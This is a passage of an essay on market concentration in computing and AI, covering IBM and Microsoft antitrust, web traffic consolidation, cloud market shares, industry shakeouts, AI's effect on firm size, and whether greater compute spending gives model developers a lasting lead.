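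Wu gives more credit to the law. The government sued IBM for monopolization in 1969 and pursued the case for 13 years before dropping it. Wu argues that the suit pushed IBM to sell its software separately from its hardware, which made room for independent software companies. The suit also made IBM cautious: lawyers decided what executives could say in meetings, and the company avoided exclusive contracts and did not try to buy Microsoft. Wu admits that many other things were changing at the time. The same caution may have made IBM a worse competitor, since its developers were not allowed to buy rivals' machines to study them.

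Microsoft kept its position because of the programs written for its system. In 1999 the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* in the antitrust case against the company described a network effect in which users wanted the operating system with the most programs and developers wrote for the one with the most users. Windows, which succeeded MS-DOS, had more than 70,000 programs. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers to a rival system, OS/2 Warp, before giving up in 1996. OS/2 Warp had about 2,500 programs and reached at most 10 percent of the market.

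The court also explained why a higher price for the operating system would not drive users away. If a $1,000 computer includes a $50 operating system, a 40 percent increase in the system's price makes the computer only 2 percent more expensive, and few people would replace their hardware, programs and files to avoid that. Intel benefited from compatibility too, because programs written for its processors would not run on most others. But AMD and a few other firms made compatible chips, so Intel never dominated processors as completely as Microsoft dominated operating systems.

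### The web grows up outside Windows

The web let developers reach users without writing programs for Windows. A web page works on any computer with a browser, and its owner can publish it by copying a file to a public folder on a server. The first commercially successful browser, Netscape Navigator, appeared in December 1994, and Microsoft released its own seven months later. The District Court thought that programs running on websites might eventually let people do without Windows, but that this was "not imminent".

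That forecast was about right. Windows was still dominant on desktop computers in 2018, as Cook (2018) noted in *Rise and fall of the Windows Empire*, but desktops had become a shrinking share of computers in use, so Microsoft's dominance there mattered less. On phones, Apple and Google owned the operating systems and ran the stores where most users got their apps.

On the early web, companies, universities and hobbyists often ran their own servers. Labovitz (2009), who measured internet traffic for the security firm Arbor Networks, reported that content was moving from these servers to large "aggregators". The browser was also replacing separate programs for email and video, so tasks that users had done on their own machines could move to a company's servers, as with webmail.

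*Internet Inter-Domain Traffic* (Labovitz, Iekel-Johnson and colleagues, 2010) provides the best early measurement. It used two years of data from 110 internet providers to calculate which networks originated the traffic that passed between networks. The top 150 networks originated 30 percent of this traffic in July 2007 and more than 50 percent two years later. The internet had about 30,000 networks, so 150 of them would have originated 0.5 percent if all networks had equal shares.

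Internet traffic consolidated quickly, but from a very low level. Google, the largest source, originated 5 percent of traffic in 2009, and the next largest less than 2 percent. The published shares imply an HHI below 100, which would indicate almost no concentration in an ordinary market. But internet traffic is not one market. A video service and a search engine do not compete for the same use, and video takes up far more capacity. In October 2010 Google had 6.4 percent of all traffic but about 65 percent of American searches (Boulton, 2010, *Google Grows Massive on the Web*). That share alone puts the HHI for search above 4,200.

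The sample leaned towards large providers in North America and Europe, and the method missed most of the content that the delivery company Akamai stored inside providers' own networks. If a website moved from its owner's server to a hosting company without gaining visitors, the method would have either missed the move or counted it as consolidation. The figures are good evidence that fewer networks were delivering the internet's content, but much weaker evidence about how many people decided what that content was.

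Later figures are patchier. Labovitz's update found that the ten largest providers originated or carried 30 percent of traffic in 2007, 41 percent in 2009 and 40 percent in 2010. Around 2012 Netflix alone accounted for 29 percent of American traffic, according to the LSE Network Economy Forum's *European Internet Traffic*. Katz-Bassett and Govindan (2015) found that Google connected directly to networks hosting more than 60 percent of end users' address blocks. The old internet had relied on a dozen or so long-distance carriers in the middle, but they lost importance to large content companies, which increasingly bypassed them.

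### Why people gathered on a few services

Cheap publishing helped create demand for a central guide to the web, because a reader can check a few dozen websites by hand but not millions. A search engine has to visit and index those pages whether it has a thousand users or a billion, so its cost per user falls as it grows. This economy of scale helps explain why there were so few good search engines. Google also paid to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones, a practice that later led to court-ordered remedies.

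Social networks depended more on network effects. People joined Facebook because their friends were there. Unlike email providers, Facebook did not connect with rival networks, so its users had to join another network to follow friends there. Bell had gained a century earlier by similarly refusing to connect with rival telephone companies.

Advertising favoured large services because small deals are expensive to arrange. Suppose each deal costs $100 to negotiate. An advertiser who wants to reach a million people would spend $100 negotiating with one large service, or $100,000 negotiating with a thousand sites that have a thousand readers each. Google reduced small sites' disadvantage by selling advertising on their behalf. The sites remained independent publishers, but Google gained a great deal of influence over their income.

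Security measures concentrated internet traffic on the web's protocol, which nobody owns. Company firewalls usually let web traffic through and blocked unfamiliar programs, so developers moved their services onto the web's standard channel, as Microsoft did with its Xbox Live game service in June 2009. Labovitz and colleagues found that 60 percent of traffic used 52 channels and protocols in 2007 but only 25 in 2009. Security on phones is closer to the case that worried Zittrain, because Apple and Google screen apps for malware and can use the same screening to refuse apps for other reasons.

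Acquisitions account for part of Google's growth in the traffic data. Google bought YouTube in 2006, before the study began, and each had slightly more than 1 percent of traffic in mid-2007. Much of Google's later increase came from moving YouTube's videos onto Google's network, so the merger appeared late in the traffic figures. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, which kept two fast-growing services from becoming independent rivals.

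Convenience is the hardest cause to isolate, but the decline of peer-to-peer file sharing offers some evidence of its effect. Peer-to-peer users send files directly to one another, so every user is also a supplier. In five networks that Labovitz and colleagues examined closely, peer-to-peer programs fell from 40 percent of traffic in 2007 to less than 20 percent in 2009. Network operators thought that many users had switched to streaming and direct downloads, which were easier to use and less likely to get them sued. Better file-sharing software and restrictions by internet providers may explain some of the fall. If the operators were right, many people gave up a highly decentralized system without a monopolist forcing them to.

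These causes call for different remedies. Regulators can block an acquisition or require networks to connect to each other, and both measures would have helped with social networks. Neither would have reduced the number of web pages or made it easier to run a server at home.

### What stayed open

The basic protocols of the web and email are still open. Anyone can start a website without Google's permission, although people may have trouble finding it without Google's help. Publishing also became cheaper and easier, because writers can use free hosted services and no longer need to know how a server works. More people could therefore publish, but over the same period control over how readers found them passed to fewer companies.

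In 1999 Linux, the free operating system, had between 10 and 15 million users, but the District Court noted that most of them ran it on servers. The shortage of programs for Linux put off PC users, but it mattered much less on servers, which may need only a few. Google later built Android on Linux and gave its basic code away, but kept control of the app store that most Android phones outside China use. A company can therefore build a layer it controls on top of open software.

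Cloud computing, the rental of computers in someone else's data centre, made it much cheaper to start an internet company. Suppose a new firm needs two servers to test its idea and will need 100 if it succeeds. Buying 100 at $5,000 each would cost $500,000 before the firm had any customers. Renting two at $200 a month each would cost $4,800 in the first year, and if the firm succeeded it could pay for the rest out of revenue. Amazon pays the large fixed cost and spreads it over thousands of customers. Netflix grew into one of the largest sources of traffic on the internet while renting from Amazon, which had a competing video service.

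The supply of cloud computing is concentrated, but less than one might expect. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 63 percent of spending in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61 percent two years earlier. For the third quarter of 2026, Haranas (2026), *Cloud Market Share Q3*, put Amazon at 26 percent of a $168 billion market, Microsoft at 19 percent and Google at 16 percent. Their combined share was again 61 percent, and the market's HHI was about 1,370, below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Amazon's share was 33 percent in 2021, according to ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market*.

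Cloud companies also compete with their customers' option to own computers. In 2025, 36 percent of computing workloads ran in the cloud and an equal share ran on companies' own premises, according to an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*. Owning computers is less attractive to a firm that has built its software around one cloud company's special features, because it would have to rewrite that software to leave.

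### Reopening through a new layer

The history of computing is better described as repeated swings between closed and open than as a single move from open to closed. The mainframe industry was concentrated from early on. Hobby computers opened up computing, and Microsoft then closed one layer of it, the operating system. The web let developers reach users without writing for Windows, until search engines, social networks and app stores came between them and their users. A history that starts in 1975 leaves out the mainframe era, which makes the open phase look like the natural beginning.

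IBM lost its dominance to the PC, and Microsoft lost its dominance to the web, because both technologies started where the incumbent had little advantage. Hobbyists in 1975 had no mainframe programs to give up, and a website needed no Windows developers. Better copies of the incumbents' own products did not end their dominance. OS/2, for example, competed directly with Windows and failed. The PC and the web were also cheap to enter. An Altair cost $395, and a web page cost almost nothing.

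A new layer is not enough by itself to displace an incumbent, though the failures are remembered less than successes like the PC and the web. In the late 1990s several companies sold network computers, simple machines that ran programs from a distant server and did not need Windows. Few people bought them, partly because ordinary PCs had become cheap. Sun's Java, which let one program run on many operating systems, did not displace Windows on the desktop either.

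Antitrust law is another possible explanation for both reopenings. IBM launched its PC in the thirteenth year of the government's case against it, and the government sued Microsoft in 1998, the year Google was founded. If Wu is right about IBM, a new layer may reopen an industry only when the incumbent is afraid to buy it or shut it out. Both cases involved a new layer and an antitrust suit, so we cannot tell from them which mattered more.

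For AI, the equivalent would be a product that does not need permission from the owners of frontier models, chips or cloud services, and that starts with users they serve badly. Small open-weight models on personal devices are one candidate. They suit people who cannot send private data to a data centre or who lack a reliable connection, and adapting one does not require a frontier model's budget. On phones, however, they would run on Apple's or Google's operating system, so users could become less dependent on the AI companies but still depend on Apple or Google, which control the app stores.

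Another candidate is an assistant that routes the user's tasks among many models, much as Quirke and colleagues propose. It could make model developers interchangeable suppliers, as MS-DOS did with PC makers, but its owner could then end up in Microsoft's position. An open protocol that let any assistant work with any model or website would avoid this at first. But the web also had open protocols, and the services built on top of them still became closed.

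AI may be the new layer that reopens the web. People can ask a chatbot instead of a search engine, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not grow out of the companies that dominated search, social networks or phones. Haranas reports that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, now has 3 percent of the cloud market, while Anthropic and the AI-focused provider CoreWeave have 2 percent each. But the incumbents have responded faster than IBM did. Microsoft, Amazon and Google invested in the newcomers, and Google builds frontier models and the chips to run them. Google's cloud revenue rose 103 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, almost twice as fast as the market.

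## Whether new technologies make firms smaller first and larger later

Telephones, radio, electricity and computers are too few and too famous to show how often industries become concentrated, but economists have also counted and measured firms in many lesser-known industries. Some studies cover the firms that produce a technology, and others cover the firms that use it. The two groups can change in opposite directions. For example, the number of tire makers could halve while the number of haulage firms that buy tires doubled.

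### Shakeouts among producers

In 1982 the economists Gort and Klepper found that the number of American firms making a new product typically rose and then fell, based on 46 products. Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, extended the records to 1991 and found the same trend in 25 of 33 products. The number of firms peaked five years after introduction for electric shavers and 53 years after for outboard motors, and the median in Agarwal's figures is about 25 years. Only five of the 33 products had peaked within 15 years, so Wu's timetable of 10 to 15 years of openness would have been too short for most of them. Seven products, including ball-point pens and video recorders, had no peak by 1991.

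In industries where the number of producers fell, output usually kept growing, so the decline was a shakeout. *Creative Destruction in Industries* (Jovanovic and Tse, 2006) found that shakeouts came sooner where technology improved faster, as measured by how quickly the product's price fell. The price of AI has been falling very fast, so its shakeout would come early if it followed this pattern. But the paper had suitable price data for only eight industries, too few to support a forecast.

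The US tire industry had one of the most dramatic shakeouts, which Buenstorf and Klepper describe in *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*. There were 157 makers of car tires in 1917. Another 249 firms entered over the next five years, and the number of makers peaked at 278 in 1922. It fell to 122 in 1929, even though output had grown strongly, and to 49 in 1950. Most firms that entered during the boom lasted less than five years.

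Even before the shakeout, the tire industry was much more concentrated than its count of 278 firms suggests. Four companies, including Goodyear and Firestone, had dominated it from the beginning, and the hundreds of newcomers never displaced them. Concentration rose further during the shakeout, and the four companies' combined share reached 79 percent in 1931.

### Why the largest producers pull ahead

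Klepper's explanation of shakeouts depends on the cost of research. A way to make each unit more cheaply is worth more to a firm that makes more units:

gain from research = saving per unit × units made − cost of research

Suppose a research project costs $1 million and cuts the cost of a tire by $1. A firm that makes 3 million tires gains $2 million from it, but a firm that makes 500,000 would lose $500,000, so the smaller firm skips the project and falls behind.

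In the full model, firms differ in when they enter and how good they are at research. Rapid growth is expensive, so the firms that entered first tend to be the largest. They do the most research, earn the highest margins and expand further, which pushes down the price. Eventually the price is too low for new firms to enter profitably. It keeps falling relative to the smaller firms' costs, and those that entered late or are worse at research have to leave.

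The model produces this result without patents, mergers or network effects. It assumes that every firm can copy its rivals' improvements for free after one period, and that a large factory is no more efficient than a small one. The leaders stay ahead because they have a head start on each new improvement, and that head start is worth more to them than to smaller firms. Free copying is therefore not enough to keep an industry open if the large firms keep innovating.

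Many firms could enter a young industry, but the early leaders often also had an advantage from another industry. Klepper noted in workshop slides that rubber companies led in tires, drug and chemical companies in penicillin, and radio companies in televisions. Of the 265 radio producers that existed when the American television industry began, the larger and more experienced ones were more likely to start making televisions, and they also survived longer.

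The evidence for Klepper's mechanism is good but mixed. *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) compared the shakeouts in American cars, tires, televisions and penicillin. If large firms were pulling ahead by finding cheaper ways to manufacture, such innovations should have become more common around the time of the shakeout. According to AcaWiki's summary of the study, they did in cars and tires, but in televisions and penicillin they were most common at the start and then declined. Klepper and Simons concluded that research did give large firms a growing advantage, through better products as well as cheaper manufacturing.

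### Rival explanations, and the case of lasers

In *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994), Jovanovic and MacDonald attributed the tire shakeout to a single large invention, the Banbury mixer, a machine for mixing rubber with chemicals that appeared in 1916. They argued that it raised the size at which a tire company was most efficient, and that companies that failed to adopt it had to leave the industry. But the mixer's manufacturer sold it in several sizes, and mixing was only one of five stages of production with similar costs. It is hard to see how one machine at one stage could have driven out more than half the industry.

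Buenstorf and Klepper give more weight to the cord tire, which had strong parallel threads in place of woven fabric and lasted longer. In 1917 only ten firms made cord tires, which accounted for 10 percent of sales. Nobody knew how popular they would become, so some established firms hesitated, which gave newcomers an opening. In 1920 Firestone found a better way to make rubber stick to the cords, and by 1922 the cord tire's share was 48 percent. Firestone's method also led to a wider and more comfortable tire. By 1925 nearly all tires were cord tires, and companies that still made fabric tires had lost their market. The large cord producers had the most customers, so they had the most to gain from improving the design, and this helped them drive out many of the firms that the cord tire had let in.

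This history also fits Utterback and Suárez's theory that a shakeout begins when one design becomes dominant. Firms can compete with different designs while customers are unsure what they want, but once one design wins, the makers of the others fail. If picking the right design were all that mattered, a small firm that chose the winning one would be fairly safe, but Klepper would expect it to keep losing ground to larger firms that made the same kind of tire.

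The newcomers' short lives may have a simpler explanation. Horvath, Schivardi and Woywode suggested that when many firms enter at once, many discover at about the same time that they are bad at the business. That could explain a wave of exits even if large firms had no advantage, but not why the four leaders' share kept rising.

Lasers were a long-lasting exception. Buenstorf and Heinisch (2018) report that the number of American producers grew for about 35 years, then fell from 172 in 1996 to 87 in 2007. In *Latent Submarket Dynamics and Industry Evolution* (2014), Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper attribute the delay to the industry's division into submarkets. Different jobs needed different kinds of laser, so a firm could spread the cost of improving one kind over only a small number of sales. A small specialist could therefore keep up with a larger company that made other kinds. The shakeout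 came after submarkets had begun to merge.

A general-purpose AI model is more like a tire than a laser, because one model can serve customers in many fields. Specialised models could keep more developers in business, but only if general models remained poor substitutes for them. A fall in the number of developers could be temporary, so it would not show that lasting consolidation had begun. *Abandoning Innovation in Emerging Industries* describes a pattern in which a young industry has a "mini shakeout", recovers to a higher peak and only later has its main shakeout. Large technology companies absorbed several AI start-ups in 2024, but the number of model developers kept rising.

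### Computers and the firms that used them

Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the argument about AI and café chains, has studied the effect of computers on firm size twice, with apparently opposite results. In *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994), he and his colleagues tried to explain why American economic activity had been shifting to smaller firms since 1975. They compared industries' investment in information technology with four measures of average firm size, including employees and sales per firm. Industries that invested more had smaller firms afterwards, and the effect was strongest after two to three years.

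Almost thirty years later, *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2023, since revised) linked computers to larger firms, using confidential census records on about 5,000 firms. Firms that spent more on information technology had higher sales, and industries that adopted it faster became more concentrated. The effects on employment were smaller and less clear. The paper's explanation is that software lets a company copy the methods of its best branch to all the others, so sales can grow faster than staff.

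The two studies measured different things, so they can't simply be read as showing that computers first made firms smaller and then made them larger. The 1994 study used industry averages, and an average can fall while the largest firms grow. Suppose an industry has one firm with 1,000 employees. Computers help it expand to 1,500 and also allow ten new firms with ten employees each to enter. Average size falls from 1,000 to about 145, even though the original firm has grown by half. A study that followed the leading firm would therefore find growth where the 1994 method would find a decline.

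The periods and industries differ too. In slides on their revised paper, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a detailed survey of technology spending that ran from 2003 to 2013, and they measured changes in concentration from 2004 to 2013. The slides also show that average employment per firm has fallen in manufacturing but risen in wholesale, retail and services. An economy that moved from factories to shops could therefore show a change of direction even if computers' effect within each sector never changed. Showing a real reversal would require applying one measure to the same kinds of firms in both periods.

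The later study has stronger evidence that computers were the cause. Large firms might simply buy more computers, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also predicted technology spending from the share of an industry's workers who sit down to work. Desk workers are more likely to use computers, and their share doesn't depend on any one firm's success. The method would mislead if industries with many desk workers were becoming more concentrated for some other reason.

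The kind of technology may also matter. Bessen (2017), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, found a strong link between rising concentration and proprietary software, which companies spend about $250 billion a year developing for their own use. The four largest firms in each industry gained the most. AI may affect firm size differently, because a small retailer can rent an AI model by the month but could not easily buy a copy of a large competitor's logistics system.

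### A century without a dip

If general-purpose technologies regularly shifted economic activity to small firms and then back to large ones, the share of the largest firms should fall for a while and then recover. The longest American series shows no such dip. It comes from *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2022), which uses tax statistics on all American corporations. Between the early 1930s and 2018, the share of corporate assets held by the largest 1 percent of corporations rose from 70 to 97 percent, and the share held by the largest 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent.

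The number of corporations grew from 463,000 in 1930 to 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1 percent grew from about 4,600 firms to 58,000. Many tiny new companies could therefore raise the top group's share just by enlarging the group. To check for this, Kwon and colleagues measured the top 1 percent's share of the top 10 percent's total, which the number of tiny firms should hardly affect, and followed a fixed group of the 500 largest firms. Both measures showed similar trends.

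Most of the increase in concentration came before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and later in services, retail and wholesale. In restaurants, concentration began to rise around the 1960s, when large chains emerged. The timing closely followed each industry's investment in research and information technology, and industries that became more concentrated also grew faster. Kwon and colleagues therefore attribute the trend mainly to economies of scale. Concentration rose under both strict and lenient antitrust enforcement, and foreign trade cannot explain the increase in manufacturing, which largely came before globalisation.

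These figures are evidence against the whole economy having decentralized and then reconcentrated, but a single industry could have done so without visibly changing them. The personal computer business went from many incompatible machines to one operating system within about 15 years, and that would barely affect a total for all of manufacturing. The asset figures also begin in 1931, after most of the change to electric motors, so they cannot show whether electricity had helped small factories before then. The figures also measure assets and sales much better than jobs, and the concentration of employment has risen only slightly since the 1970s.

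Meanwhile, customers have gained alternatives in many markets. *Concentration in Product Markets* (Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang, 2023), the study that Shapiro and Yurukoglu described, used annual surveys of about 25,000 American consumers to work out who sold what in 336 narrow markets, such as motor oil or contact lenses. The median Herfindahl-Hirschman Index fell from 2,362 in 1994 to 2,045 in 2019. The share of markets with an index above 2,500, then the official threshold for high concentration, fell from 47 to 39 percent. The web spread over those same years, so either it did not make the typical consumer market more concentrated or other forces outweighed that effect.

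Official industry statistics can miss this because they group products by how firms make them. Drink cans are in the same industry as paint cans, but plastic drink bottles are in a different one. Broad sectors can also become more concentrated while narrow markets become less so, as happened in this study. For example, a large food company that starts selling a new kind of snack adds a competitor to that market while increasing its own share of the food industry. Expansion into new regions, as in Shapiro and Yurukoglu's hardware-store example, seems to have mattered less here, because local and national concentration fell at nearly the same rate.

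The survey relies on people's reports of what they bought, but Benkard and colleagues checked its results for airlines and cars against industry data, and they matched closely. Even after the decline, the median market was still highly concentrated by today's American standard.

### What AI has done to firm size so far

Research on generative AI has mostly found more new firms, and smaller ones. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, used records of people's requests to Anthropic's Claude to estimate how much of each American industry's work involves tasks that AI can perform. They compared industries above and below the median before and after the release of ChatGPT. The number of new firms grew over 20 percent more in the industries above the median. These firms started with about 25 percent fewer employees, but there were enough of them to raise total employment in new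 firms by 7 percent.

The size of the effect depends on the data. When Bena and colleagues used official business applications, which they could sort only into about 20 broad sectors, the difference was 3.8 percent. Both figures compare some industries with others, so part of the increase could come from founders who would otherwise have started firms in less exposed industries. Some founders may also have started businesses because technology companies had laid them off. Bena and colleagues found little sign of this, since founders tended to come from employers that were still hiring.

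Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, followed 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They estimate that a start-up whose tasks were all exposed to AI cut its staff by 8 percent. The average start-up's exposure was 31 percent, which implies a cut of about 2.5 percent, mostly among junior employees. In the more exposed markets, the number of new start-ups rose by 6 percent and average size fell by 4 percent. The new firms' jobs roughly replaced those lost at existing ones. Investors also made 7 percent more investments, with first rounds that were 12 percent smaller.

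China shows a similar pattern. Cai and colleagues (2025) compared small areas with different amounts of AI expertise, using data on 12.8 million firms registered from 2021 to 2024 (the count is from Zhu's *AI as Cofounder*). More firms appeared where expertise was greater. Small firms accounted for the entire increase, and fewer large firms entered. Cai and colleagues attribute 6 percent of all new firms in the country to this effect.

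New businesses also seem quick to adopt AI. JPMorganChase Institute's *Small Business in the Age of AI* finds that 10 percent of businesses founded in 2025 were paying for AI within six months, whereas those founded in 2019 took more than six years to reach that level. This comparison overstates how much faster the newer firms were, because ChatGPT did not exist for roughly the first three years of the older ones. Job cuts are still rare among established users. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a Census Bureau survey in which 66 percent of firms used AI to help workers with their tasks and 2 percent reported reducing employment.

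All of this evidence covers the first few years after ChatGPT's release. The 1994 study of computers found its largest reductions in average firm size over a similar period, two to three years after the investment. Small firms may therefore be a first stage or a lasting result. Researchers can't yet tell which, because too few of the new firms have had time to grow, fail or be bought by a larger company.

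Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, forecast the opposite order, with AI favouring large firms first and small firms later. In their model, large firms adopt AI first because adoption has a fixed cost, such as reorganising work and training staff. When few firms use AI, cheaper AI mainly helps the large firms expand. As more small firms adopt it, they win back some of the market. Concentration peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI, and Firooz and colleagues put current American adoption at about 18 percent.

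They also found a change in the data on listed companies, measuring AI adoption by the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, if that share rose by one standard deviation more in one industry than in another (a typical difference between industries), the largest firm's share of industry sales rose by about 8 percentage points more. Between 2019 and 2025, the extra gain was 0.1 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

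The link between AI and concentration has clearly weakened but has not turned negative, so the predicted fall in concentration has not yet been observed. The prediction also depends on an uncertain adoption rate. The model is calibrated to 15.2 percent, almost exactly at the turning point, but surveys disagree widely about the true rate. Price margins kept rising after 2019 in industries that adopted more AI, so customers may gain less from the arrival of small competitors than the concentration figures alone suggest.

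Few of the new firms supply AI itself. Bena and colleagues found that only 1.3 percent of start-ups whose products depend on generative AI were building core models or the infrastructure beneath them. About 44 percent relied heavily on other companies' models, and another 51 percent combined outside models with substantial software or data of their own. These start-ups add competition in fields such as design and customer service, but most would have to rebuild their products if their model supplier cut them off.

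## Whether more compute buys a lasting lead

Most AI start-ups build on models that other companies train. Whether they keep relying on the same few suppliers depends partly on how much those suppliers' models improve with more computation. If every tenfold increase in computation improved a model by the same amount, the developer that kept spending the most could stay ahead indefinitely, but if the improvements shrank with each increase, cheaper models could almost catch up.

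### Diminishing returns

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, and colleagues published a scaling law for language models. It predicts how far a model's loss falls as its developer uses more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln p over a large body of text, where p is the probability the model gave each correct token. A loss of 2.55 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 8 percent, and a loss of 1.7 means about 18 percent.

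The law has this form:

loss = A × C^(−α) + L₀

Here C is training compute, A is a constant, and α (alpha) determines how quickly extra compute lowers the loss. L₀ is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses later estimates of 1,070 for A, 0.155 for α and 1.7 for L₀.

More compute can reduce only the part of the loss above the floor. Ten times as much compute leaves 10^(−0.155), or 70 percent, of that part. Halving that part takes nearly 90 times as much compute. Going from 10²⁰ to 10²² operations lowers the loss by 0.43, but the next hundredfold increase, to 10²⁴, lowers it by only 0.21.

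### How a small budget could catch up

Gundlach and colleagues imagine two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. One keeps spending $1,000 on each new model. The other multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, roughly as the largest developers did between 2010 and 2022.

Both benefit from progress elsewhere. Chips give 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and better algorithms get 2.8 times as much out of each operation. Effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, therefore grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year for the developer with the fixed budget. For the other it grows by 3.92 × 3.57 = 14.0. After t years, the gap between them is:

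gap in loss = A × C₀^(−α) × [3.92^(−αt) − 14.0^(−αt)]

C₀ is the compute they both started with, which makes the part before the brackets 0.85. The fixed-budget developer removes 19 percent of its remaining avoidable loss each year, and the big spender removes 34 percent. At first the big spender pulls away. Before long it has so little avoidable loss left that 34 percent of it is less than 19 percent of what the other developer still has, and the gap begins to close. The turning point comes after:

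peak time = ln[ln(14.0) ÷ ln(3.92)] ÷ (α × ln 3.57)

The gap peaks after 3.3 years. The natural logarithms of 14.0 and 3.92 are 2.64 and 1.37, and their ratio is 1.93. Dividing the natural logarithm of that ratio, 0.658, by 0.197 (0.155 × 1.27) gives 3.3 years.

| Years | Big spender's budget, as a multiple of $1,000 | Loss, fixed budget | Loss, big spender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
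| 3.3 | 70 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

After ten years, the big spender pays about $340 million for each model and gets less than half its peak lead. When the lead peaks depends heavily on α. With Kaplan's 2020 estimate of 0.057, it peaks later, after nine or ten years.

With these growth rates, the smaller developer's effective compute after ten years is what the big spender had after about five. It is almost five years behind, and the lag keeps growing, but it still catches up in loss. The argument is that the big spender's extra five years of compute growth lower its loss very little.

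People who only want to use a model should catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the size of model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold a year, and a model ten times larger corresponds to about 100 times as much training compute. Their data from commercial models fit this. The gap between the best model overall and the best one costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens narrowed on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The evidence on training is weaker. In their data, the gap between the best model and the best small one seemed constant or growing.

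### What loss leaves out

In recent models, loss only loosely tracks what customers buy. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki published loss figures for OpenAI's models and proposed that developers use loss as a common measure of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied that loss depends only on the first stage of training. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and its developer rewards good results.

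*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's Chinese account of Kaplan's post, gives figures that show how large the omission is. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, well below o3. A developer could match the leader's loss and still be well behind in reinforcement learning.

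Progress has not been steady either, though the convergence argument assumes constant growth rates. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. With constant growth rates, it should have fallen more and more slowly. General capability did not speed up nearly as much, according to 机器之心, so the faster fall in loss doesn't show that OpenAI's lead in useful skills grew sevenfold.

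Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They attribute convergence to the limited number of abilities needed to predict human text, and they are unsure whether it holds for models that learn from their own practice or generated data. They also expect small differences to matter more when AI systems compete directly, since a slightly better player can win most of the games.

### One skill, two measures

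A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues revised the argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, July 2026). They proved that the gap between the two developers eventually vanishes on any measure that has a ceiling. Test scores, for example, cannot exceed 100 percent, so both developers end up close to the same maximum. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap can last forever or keep growing. If such a measure grows smoothly, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

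Both kinds of measure can describe a single skill. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, counting length as the time a skilled person would need. The same data give the model's chance of completing a task of any fixed length. Fogelson and colleagues start both developers at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023 and let the frontier's task length double every seven months. The fixed-budget developer follows the same path at 55 percent of the speed. Their constants give these results:

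| Years | Task length at 50% success, frontier | Task length at 50% success, fixed budget | Success on a one-hour task, frontier | Success on a one-hour task, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 64 minutes | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

On the one-hour task, the cheaper model is more than 20 points behind after two years but less than 3 points behind after ten. Measured by task length, however, the gap grows from 42 minutes to about seven working years. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and the seven-month doubling time already looks too long.

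The better measure for competition is the one that matches what customers will pay extra for. A company that wants a program to sort its invoices gains little from a better model once a cheap one does the job reliably. Chess is an extreme case. Any budget smartphone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people has no reason to pay for a stronger engine. But a company that wants a month-long research project done will pay for the only model that can finish it.

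The leader can have an advantage even on a fixed task if mistakes are expensive. In the table, after ten years, the cheaper model fails on about 26 in 1,000 one-hour tasks and the frontier model on about one in 3,800. A marketing department might not notice the difference, but a bank that ran a million such tasks would have about 26,000 failures with the cheaper model and about 260 with the frontier model.

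In some markets, the best model gets all the business, however small its lead. If a government gives its whole contract to the highest scorer, a lead of a tenth of a point is worth as much as a lead of twenty points. Fogelson and colleagues expect some sectors to become concentrated and others to spread out, and they call for more research on how AI companies' revenue grows with compute. Revenue also pays for the next round of spending, so if it stopped growing, the difference between companies' budgets would shrink too.

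### Compute or better methods?

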